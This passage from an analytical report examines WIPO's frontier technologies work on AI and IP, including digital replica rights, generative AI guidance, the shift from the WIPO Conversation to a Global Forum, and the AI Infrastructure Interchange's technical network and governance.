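Synthetic media are images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or altered, including convincing copies of a real person's face or voice. WIPO used them to run the event, where Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, spoke through a digital avatar and an avatar of Till hosted the opening quiz. Speakers described good uses, such as translating a speaker's words into other languages or generating medical research data without exposing patients. They also warned of identity theft, faked evidence and online abuse.

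Several kinds of law already apply to an unauthorized copy of someone's voice. The first legal panel dealt only with law outside IP, including privacy, consumer protection and fraud. Its speakers, from Italy, the US, China, Britain and Uruguay, described civil, administrative and criminal remedies (Musiza, *Event Report*, 2025). The next panel considered IP, and some speakers thought that performers' rights under WIPO's Beijing Treaty of 2012 might help actors whose digital copies appear in films or advertisements. Another panel heard about Indian court rulings that protect artists from voice cloning.

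Since the existing law is a patchwork, the main policy question was whether to add a new IP right in a person's digital replica. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American film studios, made the case for one in the US. *Practical Considerations in a New IP Right* (Sheffner, 2025) starts from the right of publicity, the state-law right to control the use of one's identity. This right generally covers only advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses. California's statute, for example, exempts films, plays and songs. The right might therefore not stop a studio from putting a realistic copy of an actor into a film without consent.

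Sheffner described a remedy in the NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would create a federal right covering only highly realistic replicas, so a cartoon of a politician would be unaffected. The right would last 70 years after death. Websites would have a procedure for taking down unlawful copies, although negotiators were still arguing over the details. Supporters included SAG-AFTRA and the record industry but also OpenAI and Google.

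Free speech is the difficult part. Film studios care about it because they make films about real people, though they also want to stop others from copying their performers. Sheffner's list of uses that should need no consent included news, documentaries, biographical films, satire and fleeting appearances. One example was *Forrest Gump*, in which a fictional character meets real presidents. The exceptions are broad, so much would depend on how courts interpret them. A court would have to decide, for instance, when a drama about a singer becomes a free substitute for hiring the singer.

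WIPO reported that the final panel agreed that existing laws provide a basis and that countries need to work together. The panel left other questions open, including what to do when developers collect Indigenous stories without consent or payment. It also discussed Denmark's copyright amendment and a Chinese digital personal right. WIPO's report doesn't attribute views to individual panelists or explain the arguments against a replica right, though WIPO had asked for both sides in its programme. The summaries of the fourth to sixth sessions were much more useful because the secretariat recorded who held which view.

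Tang concluded that AI is a tool and that IP should continue to reward people. He said WIPO was giving member states legislative and policy advice as they weighed different approaches. Giving advice is consistent with the secretariat's view that governments aren't ready for global rules, and it leaves each country to decide whether to create the new right.

### The generative AI guide

WIPO describes its guides and clinics as results of the Conversation. The best known is *Generative AI: Navigating Intellectual Property*, published on 28 February 2024, two weeks before the ninth session. This short set of guiding principles tells businesses to assess and reduce the IP risks of an AI tool before they adopt it. WIPO had an outside lawyer, Matt Hervey of Gowling WLG, present it at the ninth session.

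An advertising agency might need such advice before using an image generator, for example. The agency can't be sure that the developer had the right to copy the pictures used to train the tool. It may not own copyright in the resulting advertisement, in which case a competitor could reuse it. If its staff type a client's unreleased plans into the tool, those plans may no longer be secret. The law could take years to settle these points, so the agency has to decide now which uses are safe enough. It might use the tool for early sketches and have a designer produce the final version.

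### The toolkit on AI inventions

The toolkit is for regulators and IP offices, and WIPO says it aims to help them deal with AI "in a structured manner". Till's statement for the Shanghai forum announced the toolkit for January 2024 but described it as help for small firms adopting generative AI. That sounds more like the guide, and the statement seems to have merged the two.

The toolkit seems to have grown out of the sixth session, where the secretariat urged policymakers to first identify the kind of "AI invention" they were dealing with, because each kind raises different questions for patent law. WIPO announced afterward that it was preparing a paper on scenarios for AI inventorship.

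One of the companies that spoke there, Meticuly of Thailand, makes a good test case. It uses AI and patients' CT scans to design titanium bone implants, which it then prints in 3D. Suppose that it applied for four different patents:

- **A new algorithm.** Michelle Azuaje Pirela, a Chilean law professor, explained that an algorithm is often an abstract mathematical model, which nobody can patent as such. Meticuly would have to show that its system as a whole solves a technical problem, such as fitting an implant to a damaged bone.
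- **A design system that contains AI.** The office would want to know how the AI works and perhaps how Meticuly trained it. Phoebe Li of the University of Sussex said that growing demands for such detail had led many developers to rely on trade secrets instead.
- **A better alloy that its engineers found with AI.** The AI is only a tool here, so the application needn't mention it, according to Nakayama Ichiro of Hokkaido University. But a patent requires an invention that would not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. If such people now routinely use AI, more inventions become obvious and the alloy may fail the test.
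- **An implant that AI invented alone.** Most of the countries that have considered the question require a human inventor. The panel's moderator, Ngozi Aderibigbe, warned that applicants might then name a person who did not invent anything, which in some countries is a ground for revoking the patent.

An official who asks only whether "AI inventions" deserve patents will therefore get a confused answer. The third kind is probably the most important in practice, because AI is becoming an ordinary research tool, but the debate in 2022 was mostly about the fourth.

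### Fact sheets, clinics and help from other units

The division's fact sheets are for readers new to a subject. WIPO's *Metaverse*, which followed the seventh session, traces the term to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* and states that the metaverse "has not quite made it from science fiction into reality yet".

In its IP management clinics, WIPO helps small firms that build their business on AI to plan how to protect it. One programme took 22 firms from eight Arab countries. At the sixth session, Chedtha Puncreobutr of Meticuly had said that many people who work with AI know nothing about the patent process and are unsure which data they may use. Afef Bohli, whose Tunisian company monitors water quality, had asked which IP right best protects an algorithm. The answer depends on the firm, so a clinic can help with questions like this that a general guide cannot settle.

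Specialists from other parts of WIPO mostly contributed as speakers. Paolo Lanteri of the Copyright Law Division was on the ninth session's panel on regulation, and Julio Raffo of the Department for Economics and Data Analytics presented patent trends at the sixth. Jorgenson, from the Patents and Technology Sector, moderated the fifth session's panel of IP office heads.

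## New forums for AI, 2025 to 2026

Member states approved WIPO's 2026/27 budget at the July 2025 Assemblies (South Centre, 2025). The plan for frontier technologies still relied on the Conversation, which WIPO intended to intensify. Eight months later, WIPO announced that a new forum would replace the Conversation and launched a separate forum for technical experts.

### The plan for 2026/27

WIPO planned five initiatives on frontier technologies for the two years:

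- hold the WIPO Conversations, with a focus on both practical tools and conceptual questions
- help governments and others, country by country or region by region, to understand how these technologies affect IP
- support the search for common approaches, so that people can cope more easily with differing AI rules
- produce practical resources, such as clinics, grass-roots projects, fact sheets and guides
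- advise member states on the IP laws and policies they need for AI

The search for common approaches addresses Gurry's 2019 concern about incompatible AI systems. WIPO had judged that member states were not ready for global norms, so it preferred voluntary technical solutions to a treaty. For example, developers in two countries that disagree about AI training could read the owner's name from the same label on a music file.

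WIPO gave no evidence for its judgment, though it is plausible. Governments were willing to negotiate on other subjects, and concluded two WIPO treaties in 2024. According to Third World Network, the copyright committee had also decided by July 2026 to start negotiating a text on exceptions for libraries, archives, research institutions and others. On AI, many countries were still writing their own laws or waiting for their courts to rule, and presumably few wanted to bind themselves before they knew the results.

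### The end of the Conversation

The Conversation's twelfth session, in October 2025, was its last. On 17 March 2026, Tang (2026) announced in *Opening Remarks to Launch of WIPO’s AI Infrastructure Interchange* that it would become an annual Global Forum devoted to AI. He said people now wanted to move "beyond identifying questions to sharing solutions and best practices". WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* also mentions a growing demand for discussions driven by member states. The Conversation was poorly suited to that because companies, law firms and interest groups had come to supply many of its speakers.

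WIPO probably didn't need fresh approval for the change, because the budget commits it to providing "a forum" and names the Conversations only in brackets. Still, member states had approved a plan that named the Conversations, and WIPO switched to a different forum less than three months into the budget period.

WIPO's attendance figures for the Conversation also conflict on the final total. *IP and Frontier Technologies* gives it as nearly 17,000 participants, while the Global Forum's page gives nearly 20,000.

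### The AI Infrastructure Interchange

WIPO uses "infrastructure" to mean the tools that identify creative works and track who owns them, not data centres. These tools include metadata (information attached to a work, such as its author), digital identifiers, watermarks hidden in a file, and fingerprinting, which lets software recognize a recording from its sound. WIPO had run webinars on copyright infrastructure from 2021 to 2023, and the eleventh Conversation led it to conclude that AI needed its own technical discussion, according to the FAQ edition of WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange*.

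Tang announced the AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) at the same Assemblies that approved the budget, although the budget's section on frontier technologies doesn't name it. Barone's *IAF at the 66th Series of Meetings of the WIPO Assemblies* quotes Kevin Fitzgerald of the International Authors Forum, who thought the AIII could help secure fair pay for human creators.

WIPO (2026) reported that more than 1,700 people registered for the launch on 17 March 2026. Tang compared AI with the early railways, whose different gauges forced passengers to change trains until experts made the tracks connect. The comparison is limited because the railway companies all wanted the trains to run, whereas some rights holders don't want AI developers to have their work at all.

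The division runs the *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* (AIII) jointly with the Copyright Management Division, according to the AIII's main page. Most of the work takes place in a Technical Exchange Network, which had over 90 experts from dozens of countries at the launch. WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026) sets out the network's rules. The secretariat selects members from companies, universities and civil society. The membership categories do not include governments.

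The secretariat rejects individual applicants who work mainly in law, policy, lobbying or marketing unless they make a compelling case that they can contribute to technical discussions. An organization may name two representatives, but only one has to be technical, so the other can be a lobbyist. Some speakers at the launch had jobs of this kind, including a manager from the public policy arm of Amazon Web Services and a director of government affairs from the publisher RELX. WIPO said that many of the speakers represented companies that would join the network, but did not say which.

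The network meets at least four times a year, mostly online and in English. Its meetings are closed and follow the Chatham House Rule, under which members may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Members must not argue for a policy or promote a product in which they have a direct financial interest. Any recommendation requires consensus. The network publishes its results but does not build anything itself. The AIII sets no policy or legal standards.

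Its first job was to map the tools that the creative industries already have and the problems that AI creates for them. This is sensible, since a photographers' agency, for example, may not know that the music industry has already solved the same problem. The mapping was also meant to find subjects that the experts could discuss without getting into policy.

### A song on its way to an AI developer

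Suppose a singer in Malawi writes and records a song. She registers it with the Copyright Society of Malawi, whose director of operations spoke at the launch. The composition and the recording have separate international codes because different people may own them. Her distributor sends the recording to streaming services with the codes and the owners' names and shares. The distributor can use a standard format from Digital Data Exchange, which also had a speaker at the launch. The services count how often people play the song, and the codes help the royalties reach her.

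An AI developer might instead find the song as a bare audio file on a website. Copying and converting a file can remove its codes, so the developer would have to identify the recording by its fingerprint and look the codes up in a database. The developer would then know whose song it was, but not whether she allowed training on it. To make that clear, she needs to state her permissions in a form that software can read. They might allow streaming but require a licence for AI training.

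If the developer buys a licence, someone still has to work out how much the artist should be paid. A streaming service can count plays, but a model trained on her song doesn't play it. The developer could pay a fixed sum per song or try to measure how much her recording contributed to each output, which is much harder.

Engineers can discuss nearly all of this without discussing the law, except for what a developer should assume when the permission field is empty. That default is a matter of copyright policy as well as a technical choice. If an empty field counts as permission, authors have the work of refusing, which is what the European Writers' Council disliked about the EU's opt-out system. If it counts as refusal, developers can't use most older recordings until somebody fills in the field.

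The AIII cannot impose such a default, and its consensus rule gives both rights holders and developers a veto. This makes a one-sided recommendation unlikely, but the network may also recommend nothing on the most important points. If its members agreed on a default and built it into their products, governments could find it hard to change later.

The AIII held its first annual meeting on 11 November 2026. These meetings are open to the public, and member states and accredited observers can speak. *WIPO's AIII Meeting* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives a detailed account, but ChatGPT-6 wrote the analysis, so readers should treat it with some caution. According to this account, the network had formed four focus groups, including ones on industry workflows, metadata and AI-generated content. Existing identifiers and licensing databases did not automatically work for AI training. Scientific publishers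 had a different problem, because AI systems that used an article may continue to present its findings after the journal retracts it. Participants also accepted that better technology does not remove the need for consent and legal authorization.

### The first Global Forum

WIPO first planned the Global Forum for late September 2026 and the AIII's annual meeting for 2 October. It then moved the Forum to 9 and 10 November and the AIII meeting to 11 November.

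In its invitation to the Forum, WIPO names only the International Bureau, which is the whole secretariat, and it has not named the division as the organizer. Enquiries go to the frontier technologies email address, so the division probably does some of the organizing. WIPO does name the division as co-host of the AIII and organizer of the new event on other technologies. The Forum covers every kind of IP right, which may be why WIPO presents it as belonging to the whole organization.

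The agenda covered new laws and regulations, major court decisions, authorship and inventorship, AI inputs and outputs, and licensing models, according to China Intellectual Property News' *世界知识产权组织召开首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛* (2026). WIPO tried out one of its own AI systems at the event, which was to interpret the speeches into seven languages, and warned listeners to expect delays and "unnatural intonations".

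Tang opened with three questions, which Wang (2026), in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua:

1. What should the IP system protect and encourage in the age of AI?
2. How can the system itself adapt faster?
3. How can creators, AI developers and the public arrive at licensing and payment arrangements that work?

The question about what to protect goes back to the 2019 issues paper. The licensing question is more specific, and the Forum and the AIII overlap on it, because a licence is of little use if nobody can identify the work or count its use. Tang also mentioned metadata, watermarks and licensing models as practical solutions to explore.

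Participants discussed authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics, and IP administration. According to Wang, they generally agreed that AI challenges the concepts of author and inventor, and that the IP system needs a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. This leaves open where the balance should lie, and Wang mentions no declaration or recommendation.

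Rules remain the responsibility of WIPO's standing committees, and the Forum was not designed to produce them. WIPO argues that the Forum can connect subjects that the committees handle separately. For example, a rule on training AI with copyright works could also affect innovation outside the creative industries. This separation is a real gap in WIPO's structure, but the Forum can only point out such connections, and a committee would still have to act on them.

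### Quantum computing and the other technologies

For technologies other than AI, the division now plans one public event a year with the IP Futures and Knowledge Management Section, WIPO's foresight unit. Each event is meant to examine one technology in depth. WIPO scheduled the first, an online event on quantum computing, for 15 October 2026. WIPO reasons that many of these technologies are developing more slowly than AI, so it makes sense to involve people who study the long-term future of IP.

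This may give the other technologies more attention than before, even though it looks like a demotion. Only three of the nine Conversations from 2021 to 2025 were not mainly about AI, so a yearly event for them would be an improvement, if WIPO keeps to the plan.

The long-term view behind the choice of quantum computing might also have helped with the metaverse, the subject of the seventh Conversation. WIPO now concedes that the vision of a single shared virtual world has "so far not materialized", although technologies such as virtual reality remain useful.

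### Tang's four-part agenda

On 7 July 2026 Tang told the Assemblies that WIPO would organize its work on AI "like the four wheels of a car". WIPO (2026) published the speech. The division works on only part of this agenda:

| Part | Who runs it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global Forum | The secretariat, with no unit named | First met on 9–10 November 2026 |
| AIII | The division and the Copyright Management Division | Began in March 2026, with a first annual meeting on 11 November |
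| AI tools for IP offices | Partly the Advanced Technology Applications Center | Pilot of trademark examination tools due by mid-2027 |
| Advice and training | Several units, including the division | Continuing |

The AIII launched in March, though Tang said in the speech that it had started in April. He also invited IP offices to share the AI tools they were developing, so that they would not all build the same thing. The training includes a project with other UN agencies for healthcare AI entrepreneurs in Africa.

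The agenda brings the division's policy work closer to the rest of WIPO but also makes the division less distinct. In 2020 the division was WIPO's AI policy unit and ran WIPO's main AI forum. It now shares the AIII with another division, and WIPO doesn't publicly credit it with the Global Forum.

### Who directs the technical work

In *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, the Centre on Knowledge Governance questions the order of WIPO's work, noting that the AIII was already running and the examination tools were in development, while the forum where member states could discuss the whole programme would not meet until November. It also asks how far decisions about metadata and identifiers will shape later policy choices, which is a reasonable concern given the empty permission field.

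Tang said in the July speech that the experts' insights would be "reported to the Member States regularly" and would inform their discussions. WIPO has also promised to publish the network's results, and governments can suggest topics at the annual meeting.

The complaint about timing is weaker than it first seems. Member states had already approved a budget that included a platform for voluntary technical solutions, and Tang had told them about the AIII eight months before it began. The eleventh Conversation, which was open to them, covered the same subject. The network's first task was only a mapping exercise, so it had not set a new standard without governments by the time they arrived in November. Private companies would have kept building these tools anyway, and member states would probably have heard less about it.

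Governments receive reports on the results, but this does not give them control over the work. The network chooses its own topics, and its rules do not oblige it to take up a government's suggestion. The secretariat selects the members and can amend the rules after consulting the network, but need not consult member states. Because of the Chatham House Rule, a delegate who reads a report cannot find out whether AI companies or record labels blocked a proposal. Governments control the money, since WIPO pays for its part in the AIII from the regular budget, but this is an imprecise way to influence which topics the network chooses.

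In an early factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)*, WIPO promised a Government Expert Group that would meet periodically if member states were interested. The later edition leaves the group out, perhaps because no government asked for it. The group could have given member states a say between annual meetings without putting officials in the experts' closed sessions. Without it, WIPO's answer largely meets the demand for transparency, but not the demand for a say in the direction of the work.

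Member states seem less worried about this than the Centre. More than 130 of them made statements at the July 2026 Assemblies, and none of the statements that Third World Network quotes mentions the AIII or the Global Forum. Iran came closest when it said that "development must remain central to WIPO's response to emerging technologies" and warned of widening gaps in knowledge and capacity. India wanted all WIPO committees to report again on what they do for development, but this would not cover the AIII because it is not a committee.

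Other complaints were about WIPO's openness in general. Brazil criticized how WIPO had chosen its senior managers, and Knowledge Ecology International, an observer, accused WIPO of increasingly negotiating norms in secret. At the budget committee a year earlier, several states had asked for more detail on spending. That request also applies to the AIII, because the sector's plan doesn't list a separate sum for it.

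The governments that spoke about the AIII supported it. Barone reports in *IAF Intervention at WIPO's AIII Launch* that Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, wanted solutions to be open, responsive and inclusive. Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, called for a fair licensing infrastructure that rewards everyone in the value chain. Fitzgerald backed Urtasun and asked WIPO to add licensing models in a second phase, starting "quite soon". He pointed out that WIPO had published non-binding models before. But a model licence would be difficult to write without taking a view on what AI developers owe creators, a question the AIII's rules are meant to exclude.
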